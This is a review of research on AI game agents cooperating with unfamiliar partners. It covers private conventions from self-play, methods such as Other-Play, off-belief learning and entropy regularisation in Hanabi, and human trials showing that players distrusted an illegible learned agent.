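# Game AI Teammates and Cooperation with Unfamiliar Humans: Evidence from Hanabi, Overcooked, Diplomacy and Shooters

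## What it means to cooperate with a stranger, and how it is tested

Over the past decade, researchers have built AI players that cooperate with other players. They have tested them mainly in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own; Overcooked, a video game about cooks in a shared kitchen; Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliance; and team shooters. The trials most relevant here paired these systems with people they had never played with before. The results vary a lot, because an agent can score almost perfectly with a copy of itself and still play badly with anyone else.

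### Self-play and cross-play

Most strong game-playing programs learn by self-play. The program plays an enormous number of games with copies of itself and adjusts its policy (the rule that picks an action from what the player has seen so far) to raise the score. This works well for two-player games of pure conflict, such as chess or Go. If self-play converges in such a game, it reaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Each player's equilibrium strategy then does at least as well, on average, against any other opponent. Cooperative games offer no such guarantee, because they often have many equilibria with equally good scores, and a player following one may score nothing with a partner following another.

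*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two players who cannot talk each pull one of ten levers and earn a point if they pull the same one. Self-play agents agree on a lever during training and earn the full point, but two agents from separate runs match about one time in ten. If the reward for one lever is cut to 0.9, self-play agents avoid it because the other nine are worth more. Two strangers should choose it because it is the only lever both can single out, and picking at random among the other nine would earn them an average of about 0.11 points.

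The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25. Twelve self-play agents averaged 23.97 with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another, because they had learned different codes for their hints. One agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its new partner took it as an instruction to play the second card.

Cross-play means testing agents with partners that trained separately. If J(A, B) is the average score when agent A takes the first seat and B the second, the pair's cross-play score is ½[J(A, B) + J(B, A)], which averages over both seatings. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train one method several times from different random seeds, record the score of every pairing in a grid, and compare the diagonal (self-play) with the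 other entries (cross-play). A wide gap means that the agents depend on arbitrary habits from their own training. Researchers also use the term for pairings between different methods, which is a harder test, so a cross-play score means little unless the reader knows which kind of pairing produced it.

### Zero-shot coordination and ad hoc teamwork

Zero-shot coordination means cooperating with a new partner without joint practice or a prior agreement on how to play. Hu and colleagues formalized the problem in the Other-Play paper. In their version, several designers must choose a general learning rule for agents that will later play together in games nobody has yet specified. The designers may agree on the rule but not on any moves, and each may assume that the others built their agents for the same purpose. That last assumption fits people badly, since they have not run the training algorithm,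 so a solution to the formal problem gives reason to hope for success with people but does not demonstrate it.

Ad hoc teamwork is an older and broader problem. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) introduced it with the example of a cyclist who is badly hurt in a fall in a foreign park. The bystanders share a goal but no language, and none of them knows who has a phone or first-aid training. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines the task as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates "without prior coordination". The agent may adapt during play, as a footballer in a pick-up game might go in goal after noticing that the team has no keeper. Its teammates may be old programs that nobody can alter, or may not know that they are on a team. Stone and colleagues proposed testing an agent by having it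 replace a random member of a team that can already do the job, and repeating this over many teams and tasks. A second agent is tested in the same places, and the one with the higher total score is judged better.

A human partner fits this second problem better, because people adjust to a teammate within minutes and bring habits that no designer chose.

### Lewis on convention

The standard philosophical account of such habits comes from David Lewis's *Convention* (1969), which begins with coordination problems. For example, when a telephone call cuts out, one party must ring back while the other waits. It hardly matters who does which, but each has to guess what the other will choose. A convention is a regularity that solves a recurring problem of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) lists the five conditions: everyone in the population conforms to the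 regularity; everyone expects the others to conform; everyone has roughly the same preferences over the outcomes; everyone prefers general conformity so long as nearly all the others conform; and there is an alternative regularity, incompatible with the first, that everyone would have preferred to follow if nearly all the others had followed it. All this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Driving on the right is a convention by this definition, while eating and sleeping are regular behaviours but not conventions.

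The account is useful for software because it does not require anyone to have agreed to anything. The condition about alternatives matters most for games, because it separates convention from plain information. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Hanabi. When a partner tells you that one of your cards is green, the rules guarantee that it is green, so the colour is grounded information. If the two of you reveal colours only for cards that are ready to play, "green" also means "play this". That second meaning is a convention, since another signal could have carried it. Grounded play uses only grounded information to interpret a partner's past actions.

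Lewis's conditions for a convention are demanding, and philosophers have disputed nearly all of them. Tyler Burge objected that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, as in an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. Trained networks raise the same difficulty, since it is strange to attribute common knowledge to them. Work on games mostly uses a looser notion, which Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, describe as regularities that give an action "a meaning beyond its direct effect". *Convention for One Thought* (2026) argues that a single person can have conventions, which coordinate past and future selves. A self-play agent's private code looks like a convention of this kind, shared only among copies of the agent.

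Strangers can share conventions too. Many players on the Hanabi site hanab.live learn a published system of hint meanings, the H-Group conventions, before they play together. Fukushima and Puphal looked at pairs whose records contained a single game together and almost no other games. These near-strangers' plays failed 22.1 percentage points less often than predicted from the literal content of the hints, most likely because both players already knew the same conventions. "Stranger" can therefore mean someone whose habits are unknown or merely someone one has not met, and the two pose quite different problems for an agent.

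### The Cat and Dog game

Hu and colleagues devised a small game in 2021 that makes it possible to calculate exactly how sure a player must be of a shared convention before relying on it. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog. A barrier hides it from Bob, who can guess which it is. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn a lamp on or off without losing points, but the rules attach no meaning to the lamp. She can also give up 5 points to remove the barrier, for a sure net gain of 5, or quit for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess for half a point.

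Let p be the probability that Bob reads the lamp as Alice intends. If he acts on the signal, it is worth on average

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

Signalling is worth 20p − 10 points on average, so it beats removing the barrier to reveal the animal, which guarantees 5, only when p exceeds 75 per cent. With no shared history, p is 50 per cent and signalling is worth 0, less than Alice would get by quitting. At 60 per cent it is worth 2, which is better than quitting but still worse than revealing the animal. When the partners certainly share a code, signalling is worth the full 10, so Alice gives up 5 points each time she removes the barrier instead.

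If a right guess earns W, a wrong one loses L and the safe option earns S, signalling is worthwhile only when the probability of a right guess, p, is greater than (S + L)/(W + L). Raising the penalty for a wrong guess from 10 to 30 increases the required probability from 75 to 87.5 per cent, while lowering it to 5 reduces the required probability to two-thirds.

Hu and colleagues trained ten self-play agents on this game. All used the lamp, some with "on" for cat and some with "on" for dog, so about half the pairings scored +10 and the other half −10. Off-belief learning, a training method designed to keep such codes out, produced agents that removed the barrier and earned 5 with any partner from the same method. An evaluation by self-play alone would have rated the first set of agents twice as good as the second. (Language models often gamble on the lamp as well, and in tests by Hayler,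 Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, mixed pairs of models scored well below the safe 5.)

The calculation is easy because p is given. In a real game the agent doesn't know p, and if it always assumes its partner doesn't know the code, it does worse than it could whenever the partner does.

### Legibility and predictability

A teammate can also show its goal by the way it moves, without any code. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguished two properties that people tend to confuse. Legibility is how quickly and correctly an observer can infer the goal from the movement. Predictability is how well the movement matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Their mathematical models of both properties assume that observers expect efficient motion.

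When a robot arm has to fetch the right-hand one of two cups standing side by side, people who know its goal expect it to reach straight for the cup. But for the first half of the way, the same movement would suit the left-hand cup almost as well. If the arm swings out wide to the right instead, an observer can tell the goal early, because that would be a poor route to the left-hand cup. The wide swing also takes longer and looks odd to anyone who already knew the goal. Experiments by Dragan and colleagues confirmed that making a motion predictable can conflict with making its goal clear early.

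*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) tested exaggerated robot paths on novice users and found that exaggeration improved legibility as long as the motion stayed within a set distance of what people expected. Beyond that distance, users found the motion confusing and grew less confident about the robot's intent. Games produce the same tension between efficiency and legibility whenever one efficient move fits several plans, and a score-maximising agent has no particular reason to choose a move that makes its plan clearer.

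### What each kind of test partner can show

The easiest way to test an agent with an unfamiliar partner is to pair it with an agent from another training run of the same method. In 2020 Hu and colleagues used this test, called cross-play, as a convenient proxy for play with people, reasoning that a method whose own runs cannot cooperate is unlikely to cooperate with a person. Success in cross-play is weaker evidence than failure, because the runs share their code and may share its quirks. Wolski and colleagues tested part of this concern in Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. They built 22 versions of Other-Play, a method that discourages arbitrary choices between equivalent options, by varying the details of the code, and discarded the 11 that played badly even in self-play. Among the rest, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions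 averaged 4.85. Random seeds were therefore a fair substitute for independent implementations, at least for this method in this game.

In the Hanabi tests that Hu and colleagues published in 2021, Other-Play agents scored much lower with partners built by a different method. They averaged 21.77 points with agents from other runs of Other-Play, 4.05 with a bot that favoured colour hints, and 8.55 with a program trained to imitate human players.

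That imitator is called a human proxy. It is usually made by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns from recorded games to predict a human player's next action. A proxy can play thousands of games and is the same for every agent tested, which makes comparisons fair, but its quality depends on the records. *Partner-Aware Hierarchical Skill Discovery for Robust Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), an Overcooked paper, notes that clones built from limited data can favour one dominant action and sometimes stall. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, took more care with their Hanabi proxies, testing the proxies' predictions on human games held back from training and comparing the style of play in 50,000 proxy games with that in the human records. Even so, a clone of this sort learns from people playing with other people, so its training records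 don't show how those players would have responded to a machine's strange move. Clones also cannot report confusion, as human players can.

Only trials with real people directly measure how well an agent cooperates with unfamiliar humans, and such trials tend to be small. For the first test of Other-Play, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club, who each played one game with each of two bots. The self-play bot had averaged 20.99 when paired with agents of the same design trained from other seeds, which gave almost no indication of how poorly it would do with people. With them it averaged 9.15, compared with 15.75 for the Other-Play bot. Because each person played only one game with each bot, the trial could not show whether people get used to a partner. Some newer Overcooked studies, including *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), use trained agents,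 proxies and live participants together. However, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers rarely test whether cross-play rankings hold with humans, and outlines a 100-participant study to do so.

### Three questions to ask of every case

An agent can be tested on how well its team scores, whether it follows human conventions, and whether people can read its intentions. Doing well on one of these does not guarantee doing well on the others. The most advanced Hanabi agent that Fukushima and Puphal examined averaged 24.16 points, while the human games in their main collection averaged 18.52, yet the humans' plays showed more reliance on convention. Alice earns a respectable 5 by removing the barrier, without using any convention. Readability has to be measured separately, for example by asking the human partner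 mid-game what the agent is about to do. A high score does not show that people can read the agent, since a skilled person may work around a teammate they do not understand, and a skilled agent may do most of the task itself.

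## Hanabi agents trained to avoid private conventions

Much of the research on private codes uses Hanabi, because its players cannot do well by exchanging literal information alone. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the game as a benchmark and found that the learning agents of the time were unreliable with partners they had not trained with.

### The rules, and how much one hint can mean

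Two to five players try to build five stacks of cards, one for each colour, in order from 1 to 5. The 50-card deck has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5 in every colour. Players hold five cards each, or four in games with four or five players. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player uses one of the team's eight shared information tokens, names a colour or a rank, and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token. A played card joins its stack if it is the next one needed; otherwise the team loses the card and one of its three lives.

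Completing a stack also recovers a token. The game ends when all five stacks are complete, when the team loses its third life, or when everyone has had one last turn after the deck runs out. Each stacked card is worth a point. A team that loses all its lives scores zero under the published rules, but some researchers let it keep its points, as Hu and colleagues did in their 2020 trial with people.

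Bard and colleagues calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game: eight from the starting tokens, 17 from discards and four from completed stacks. The team has 25 cards to play, and fully identifying a card usually takes two hints, one for its colour and one for its rank. Some hints cover several cards, but there are still too few to fully identify all 25.

Players can learn more than a hint's literal content by asking why a teammate gave it. In an example from Bard and colleagues, Alice, Bob and Carol take turns in that order. Bob holds a playable red 1 and a yellow 1 that is useless because the yellow stack already has a 1. Carol holds a playable blue 1. Alice points to Bob's red card and says "red", which literally gives him only the card's colour. But Alice could have told Carol about the blue 1, so she probably would not have used a hint token on Bob's card unless he could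 play it now. Because she named the colour rather than the rank, Bob can also infer that he probably has another 1, which he should not play.

Experienced players extend this with a move called the finesse. Alice tells Carol that one of her cards is a 2. The card is red, but the only 2 that can be played now is white, so Carol will probably take it for the white 2 and play it by mistake. Bob sees this coming and assumes Alice has a reason for it, which is probably that he holds the red 1 in a place he can guess, such as his newest card. He plays it, Carol's red 2 then fits, and the team has played two cards for one token.

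Beginners use hints to signal playable cards in their first game, according to Bard and colleagues. They can do this with strangers because the player who receives the hint can work out its meaning from the situation and by assuming that the other player is trying to help.

### How self-play produces private codes

In self-play, a hint can acquire a meaning by accident. Suppose that early in training an agent happens to say "blue" slightly more often when its partner's leftmost card is playable. The partner then gains by playing that card whenever it hears "blue", which makes the hint more useful, so the agent gives it more often. Eventually "blue" means "play your leftmost card", an example from *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023). Another training run may settle on "red", which would work just as well.

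Such codes are also hard to unlearn. The meaning of a hint depends on every other situation in which the agent would give the same hint, so changing one part of the code can make the rest misleading. Bard and colleagues point out that agents can therefore misjudge the value of a change when they explore by varying one action at a time.

The twelve self-play agents in the 2020 experiment by Hu and colleagues used a method called the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) and averaged 2.52 points with one another. The researchers trained another twelve with an extra task, predicting whether each of their own cards was playable, safe to discard or unknown. The average with unfamiliar partners rose to 17.65. The extra task apparently pushed agents towards acting on facts about the cards, which are the same in every run.

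### Other-Play

Other-Play targets the arbitrary choices directly by using the game's symmetries, which are ways of renaming moves, cards or positions that leave the rules and rewards unchanged. In Hanabi, for example, players could swap red and blue throughout and still have the same game.

Self-play looks for the pair of strategies with the largest average score, J(A, B). Other-Play looks for the pair with the largest value of

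average over all symmetries φ of J(A, φ(B)),

where φ(B) is strategy B with the names changed. A strategy gets a high value only if it still works when the partner has made the arbitrary choices differently.

The lever game with nine levers worth 1 point and one worth 0.9 shows the effect. The nine are interchangeable, so the symmetries are all the ways of shuffling them, while the 0.9 lever stays where it is. If both players pull lever 3, self-play gives the strategy a value of 1. Under Other-Play, the partner's lever 3 becomes any of the nine with equal probability, so the players match one time in nine and the value drops to 0.11. If both players pull the odd lever, shuffling makes no difference and the value is 0.9. For players who each pull the odd lever with probability q, the value is

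0.9q² + (1 − q)²/9,

which is largest when q = 1. By the same reasoning, the odd lever would still be the best choice if it paid only 0.12.

Hu and colleagues proved that if one of two designers uses Other-Play, the other cannot do better with a different method. The proof assumes that the moves have no labels that both sides could use to coordinate.

In Hanabi, Other-Play treats the 120 possible rearrangements of the five colours as the symmetries. At the start of every training game, each agent receives its own random rearrangement, so a card that looks blue to one may look red to the other. The code "blue means play your leftmost card" fails because the hint arrives as a random colour. Adding Other-Play to the agents with the prediction task raised their average score with unfamiliar partners from 17.65 to 22.07 and barely lowered their self-play score.

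Some private codes survive Other-Play's shuffling of the colours. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", and shuffling does not disrupt this code because the meaning is the same for every colour. Other-Play does not shuffle the ranks, and it consistently produced agents that used rank hints to tell a partner to play a card.

In practice, someone also has to list the symmetries beforehand, which is easy for Hanabi's colours but easy to get wrong elsewhere. In a version of Overcooked with a hidden recipe, earlier researchers shuffled the ingredients and reported an average of 47 points between separately trained Other-Play agents. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) reports 116.8 with the same shuffling after centring each agent's view on itself. With the older view, the agents had formed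 additional private conventions based on fixed positions in the kitchen.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) presents a method for learning symmetries from the game, including equivalences beyond renaming. The learned symmetries are approximate, and the method may miss some. Even a complete list would not always ensure coordination, since a game can have several incompatible Other-Play solutions.

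### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues designed off-belief learning in 2021 to control what an agent infers from its partner's behaviour. The method needs no list of symmetries. Ordinary self-play uses the same policy to interpret the partner's past actions and to predict its future ones. Off-belief learning uses a fixed policy, π₀, to interpret past actions and the policy that the agent is learning, π₁, to predict future ones.

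At the first level, π₀ picks actions at random. Suppose that at the start of a game Bob hears that one of his cards is green. He interprets the hint as though a random player had given it. A random player's choice of hint doesn't depend on whether the card is useful, so Bob learns only that he holds one of the ten green cards. Three of these are 1s, so the card has a 30 per cent chance of being playable, before he allows for the cards he can see. That is too risky, so he waits for more information.

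Bob then values each of his actions by assuming that everyone plays π₁ from now on. Without this assumption, the method would produce a far too pessimistic agent. If Alice expected Bob to keep acting at random, she would have no reason to tell him anything. Because she expects him to use information sensibly, she learns to give him the facts he needs. In the Cat and Dog game, agents that treated the partner as random in both past and future took the 1-point exit instead of removing the barrier.

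For each action a, the agent computes

Q(a) = average over the possible hidden cards, as judged by π₀, of [the immediate reward for a + the later score if everyone plays π₁],

and then chooses a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/T). The constant T sets how much randomness remains. When T is small, the agent nearly always picks the best action and divides its choice evenly between exact ties.

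Hu and colleagues proved that this procedure has only one solution for a given π₀ and T. The reason can be seen by working backwards from the last turn, where π₀ fixes the agent's beliefs and the rules fix the rewards, so each action has a definite value. That leaves only one solution for the turn before, and so on back to the start. In self-play, however, the best hint depends on how the partner will read it, and the best reading depends on when the partner gives the hint, so many different codes are self-consistent.

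Hanabi has too many situations for an exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues trained a second network to guess the player's hidden hand, assuming that π₀ had chosen the earlier moves. During training, the agent plays its chosen action both in the real game and in an imagined game with a hand sampled from those guesses, and it learns from the imagined result. Giving the literal beliefs to an ordinary self-play agent as an input would not have been enough, because the agent would still have developed codes.

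The level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points in self-play without any conventions. They knew both the colour and the rank of more than 60 per cent of the cards they played. They knew only the rank of about another 28 per cent, but inspection showed that those cards were safe to play whatever their colour.

The level-1 policy then becomes π₀ for level 2. A level-2 agent interprets past actions as those of a player who shares useful facts, so it takes a hint about a card as a sign that the card matters. If its partner passes up an action that looks good, the agent infers that the partner has seen a reason against it. This brings back some of the reasoning in Alice's "red" hint, in the same way in every run. Levels 3 and 4 each build on the level before. By level 4, the average score was 24.10 in self-play and 23.76 with agents from other runs.

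In practice, separate runs began to diverge at higher levels of the Cat and Dog game, because some situations arise so rarely in training that small errors build up from level to level.

The method's single solution is not guaranteed to be good, either. The method assumes that players take turns, so simultaneous moves must be put in order, with the earlier move hidden from the later player. In the lever game, the second player would then assume that the first had pulled a lever at random. The nine levers worth 1 point would seem equally good, and the odd one slightly worse, so the second player would choose among the nine. The first player would anticipate this and do the same. They would match one time in nine and average about 0.11 points, compared with 0.9 under Other-Play.

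### Strong entropy regularisation

A much simpler change to self-play had a similar effect. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the available actions. Many training algorithms add a small bonus for entropy so that agents keep exploring. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, tried much larger bonuses than usual.

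The researchers illustrate the idea with a game in which two players each choose one of three actions at the same time. If either player chooses the third, the pair earns 1 point. Otherwise they earn 2 for choosing the same action and lose 2 for choosing different ones. Ordinary self-play settles on the first action in some runs and the second in others, so pairs of agents from different runs average 0. A large entropy bonus keeps both players close to random during training. Against a random partner, the first and second actions each earn a third of a point on average and the third earns 1, so every run comes to prefer the third. After training, the researchers remove the randomness by having each agent always take its most probable action, so any two agents choose the third action and earn 1 point.

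Forkel and colleagues proved that, in every cooperative game of the kind they studied, training leads to the same policy from any starting point if the bonus is large enough. That policy must respect the game's symmetries, because if it favoured one of two equivalent options, swapping their names would produce a second solution. The proof covers policies stored as a table and training in infinitely small, exact steps. An earlier version also covered larger, noisy steps, but the researchers found a mistake in that part and now offer it as a conjecture.

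With the bonus set at 0.01, the two-player Hanabi agents averaged 15.45 with partners from other training runs. With the bonus at 0.05, they averaged 24.45, higher than any specialised method had reached. The average rose even more with four players, from 0.31 to 24.10.

| Training method (two-player Hanabi) | Self-play | Cross-play with other runs of the same method | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | Hu and colleagues, 2021 |
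| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | Hu and colleagues, 2021 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | Hu and colleagues, 2021 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | Hu and colleagues, 2021 |
| Self-play, entropy bonus 0.01 | 24.51 | 15.45 | Forkel and colleagues |
| Self-play, entropy bonus 0.05 | 24.48 | 24.45 | Forkel and colleagues |

The entropy method also takes less computing time. A two-player run took Forkel and colleagues a little over 40 hours on one graphics processor, while six levels of off-belief learning took more than 240.

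It fails when good cooperation requires reliable partners during training. In a version of the Cat and Dog game with an 8-point penalty for removing the barrier, Alice and Bob can still score 2 points by removing it, compared with 1 if Alice quits. But a bonus large enough to eliminate the lamp codes also makes Bob so erratic that Alice cannot rely on him to name an animal he can see, so she learns to quit. In the game Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

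### Why compatible agents may not suit people

All three methods make agents from separate training runs compatible by reducing the role of chance in what they learn. That is enough when both partners were trained with the same learning rule, but a person may have quite different habits.

Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*, tested how well Hanabi agents play with partners trained by a different method. They paired 128 agents from nine training methods and ran 2,500 games per pairing. Off-belief agents averaged 24.2 points with one another and 5.2 with agents from the other methods. The best Other-Play agents dropped from 22.1 to 13.1. These figures are somewhat unfair to off-belief learning, because most of the other agents were variants of SAD and many had private conventions that no outsider could have known. Still, they show that near-perfect cross-play scores within a method can depend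 on both partners having learned the same unusual policy.

Lucas and Allen's method trains an agent to work with many styles of play. Its training partner receives a random number at the start of each game and earns a bonus for playing in a style from which the number can be guessed. Their best agents scored only 22.5 in self-play but averaged 14.2 with agents trained by other methods, the highest such average in the experiment.

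Human habits differ from random codes because they have reasons and histories behind them. In their 2021 paper, Hu and colleagues acknowledged that off-belief learning lacks two features of human play: people discard predictably, and they adapt to a partner during the game. People also coordinate using labels. Two friends who lose each other in New York may both head for the same landmark because they know it is famous. Other-Play rules out this reasoning among options that are equivalent under the game's symmetries. Two people who both thought of "lever 1" as the obvious choice would earn the full point, which an Other-Play agent would never try for.

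Some evidence suggests that avoiding private conventions helps agents play with people. Human players scored more with the Other-Play bot than with the self-play bot, and level-4 off-belief agents averaged 16.76 with a human proxy, about twice the Other-Play average. But better cross-play does not reliably lead to better scores with human-like partners. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), high-entropy agents averaged 24.43 with one another but 11.64 with a different human proxy, no better than ordinary low-entropy agents.

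### Agreeing on something during the game

Training agents to avoid arbitrary choices does not help when the partners must make one. In the simplest lever game, with ten levers all worth 1 point, Other-Play can do no better than chance. People might look at one lever and see whether their partner looks at it too.

Benintendi and colleagues built a form of this into Other-Play. Their method, Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming (MATE), uses the attention map from each agent's network, which shows how much weight the network gives each part of the scene. At every step, the agent receives its partner's previous map as an extra input. Training also rewards the agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next.

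One test of MATE used a game in which two agents have seven steps to settle on one of five cards before each chooses privately. The colours and positions are shuffled separately for each agent during training. Ordinary self-play agents always chose the same card as their training partners but matched agents from other runs only at chance. Other-Play agents were at chance with both, and high-entropy training did not help. MATE agents matched partners from other runs 82 per cent of the time.

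Part of this advantage comes from having an extra communication channel, but the channel was not enough by itself. When the researchers removed the training signal that tied attention to objects, the agents fell back to chance. When they removed Other-Play instead, the agents matched perfectly in self-play but only at chance level with others, so they had turned attention into another private convention. In the Overcooked version with a hidden recipe, MATE averaged 132.2 between runs and high-entropy agents averaged 125.3, a difference well within the uncertainty of the high-entropy average.

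The researchers did not test MATE in Hanabi or with people. A human partner has no attention map to share, so an agent would need a substitute, such as the person's gaze, though people might look at things for other reasons.

### Learning which conventions a partner can follow

In *ConventionPlay*, Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026) take almost the opposite approach from Other-Play. They argue that people often settle on conventions shaped by their own experience even when a more obvious solution exists, so an agent should be ready to use whatever convention its partner knows.

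The method first trains self-play agents, each with a fixed convention. It groups them by how well they score with one another and treats each group as one convention. It then trains more flexible partners, each able to follow several of the conventions but not all. The final agent trains with both kinds. Because it cannot tell at first which kind of partner it has, it learns to try a valuable convention for a few moves and see whether the partner follows.

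In a repeated matching game where some matches scored more than others, the final agent kept trying for three to six moves with a stubborn partner, while most rival agents gave in after one to three. This persistence slightly lowered its normalised score with fixed partners, which was 36.6 against 37.4 for the best rival. With flexible partners it scored 52.6, against 48.1 for the best rival and about 24 for the rival that had done best with fixed partners. The advantage was larger in a simulated manufacturing task, where agents trained only with fixed partners often waited for their partner to commit and made no progress.

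In the Cat and Dog game, ConventionPlay would spend a few moves finding out how likely its partner is to understand a signal, whereas first-level off-belief learning assumes that no signal has a shared meaning. The experiments involved only a handful of conventions and no human partners. Training also weights the conventions equally, which assumes that a new partner is equally likely to follow any of them. Hanabi would be a much harder test, because its conventions overlap and build on one another, and the team can lose a life if a player wrongly guesses what a partner understands.

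## Hanabi agents with human partners

Trials of Hanabi agents with people are uncommon because they take a lot of time and effort. The earliest test of Other-Play recorded only scores. In other trials, researchers also asked players what they thought of their partner, and people often disliked agents they scored well with.

### Other-Play against self-play

Hu and colleagues had 20 board-game club members play Hanabi with two bots. The players averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They knew the game but were not experts, and the researchers told them nothing about how either bot worked. Because the order of the cards can make a game easy or unwinnable, two people played each deck, one with each bot. The researchers also alternated which bot came first so that practice would not favour either.

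The Other-Play bot scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three. If the bots were equally good, the probability of Other-Play scoring higher on at least 15 of the 18 untied decks would be about 0.004.

Both averages include points that teams kept after losing all three lives, though the published rules would score those games as zero. The Other-Play bot was clearly the better partner, but its teams still lost all their lives in nine of 20 games, compared with 17 of 20 for the self-play bot.

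Hu and colleagues also described playing with a related Other-Play agent themselves. It tended to use a colour hint to tell its partner to save a card, or to follow the colour hint with a clarifying rank hint. They thought this was easy to understand, though experienced players would find it unusual. They called the human results preliminary and did not report asking the club members whether they had understood the bot.

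### A blind comparison with a rule-based agent

In a study published in 2021, Hosea Siu, Ross Allen and other researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared the Other-Play bot with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. SmartBot had the best self-play score of any rule-based Hanabi agent, an average of 23.0, but the researchers found no earlier test of it with people or with other kinds of agent. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to like it more, because its designers had built it for unfamiliar partners.

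Twenty-nine adults took part by video call. After a short practice game, each played three games with one agent and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order across participants. After every game, players rated twelve statements, including "I understand the agent's intentions" and "I do not trust the agent", on a seven-point scale. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two agents.

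Scores did not differ significantly between the agents (p = 0.71). Scores rose from the first set of games to the second, probably because people adapted their play.

In the final comparison, participants favoured SmartBot, the rule-based agent, on seven of the eight questions. They preferred playing with it, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. They also considered it more reliable, a better Hanabi player and better at understanding the game. The question about mental workload had no clear winner. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's news article about the study, all 29 participants clearly preferred SmartBot, but the published statistics show only that the average answer favoured it.

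Even people who did very well with Other-Play preferred SmartBot. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one of them twice, and all three reported the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. The table shows their totals and those of participant 2, who had the highest combined total in the study.

| Participant | Total over three games with Other-Play (maximum 75) | Total over three games with SmartBot (maximum 75) | Preference (1 = strongly Other-Play, 7 = strongly SmartBot) |
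|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 | 54 | 6 |
| 6 | 57 | 28 | 7 |
| 19 | 68 | 48 | 7 |
| 20 | 70 | 35 | 7 |

These four are not typical, but they are evidence against the idea that people simply preferred whichever agent earned them more points. Across all the games, players' ratings of how well the team was doing rose slightly with the score (correlations of about 0.28), but their ratings of how well the agent was playing were not significantly related to the score.

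### Why players gave up on the learned agent

Some players became frustrated when their hints seemed to have no effect. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one said of the Other-Play bot. Similar frustration later led to the remark, "At this point, I don't know what the point is." A player who gives a hint usually has a particular response in mind. When the agent does something else, the player has wasted a token and has less reason to use the next one.

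Jaime Pena, another of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that one participant was so stressed by the agent's play that they got a headache. Another participant called the rule-based agent "dumb but workable" and said that the learned one knew the rules but did not play like part of a team. The researchers found that strange moves damaged trust most, especially when players could not see any immediate benefit. In Hanabi, the partner has to work out what a move means and act on it, so a move that only the agent understands may be useless to the team. In a competitive game, a strange move can be brilliant, as commentators discovered in 2016 when DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players.

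Some participants stopped trying to cooperate with Other-Play, and people sometimes found it undemanding only after they had given up on it. This helps to explain the workload ratings, which on their own could have made a bad partner seem easy to work with.

The researchers traced part of the problem to Other-Play's assumption that the partner has also prepared for play with strangers by a similar method. Human Hanabi players usually prepare by agreeing on conventions before a game and discussing what went wrong afterwards, and they could do neither with this agent. Some private conventions also survive Other-Play's training, and a person would need many games to notice one.

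That account fits the comments, but the study measured whether people felt they understood the agent, which is only indirect evidence of legibility. It also measured predictability with a question about reliability, though a player might call a perfectly predictable agent unreliable because it plays badly.

Allen suggested that players might come to trust the same agent, without any change to its play, if they could ask about a puzzling move after the game and get a sensible answer. The 2021 study did not test this.

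### Expertise, agents and sample size

Most participants were experienced players, which affected the result. The researchers classed the 19 who rated their Hanabi experience above 5 on the seven-point scale as experts and the other ten as novices. In the ratings after each game, novices scored the two agents similarly. Experts gave Other-Play much lower marks than novices did for teamwork, comfort, and how well player and agent understood each other. The two groups did not differ significantly in their ratings of SmartBot, so the gap came from experts' dislike of Other-Play rather than a special fondness for the rule-based agent. A trial with mostly novices might have found a much weaker preference for SmartBot.

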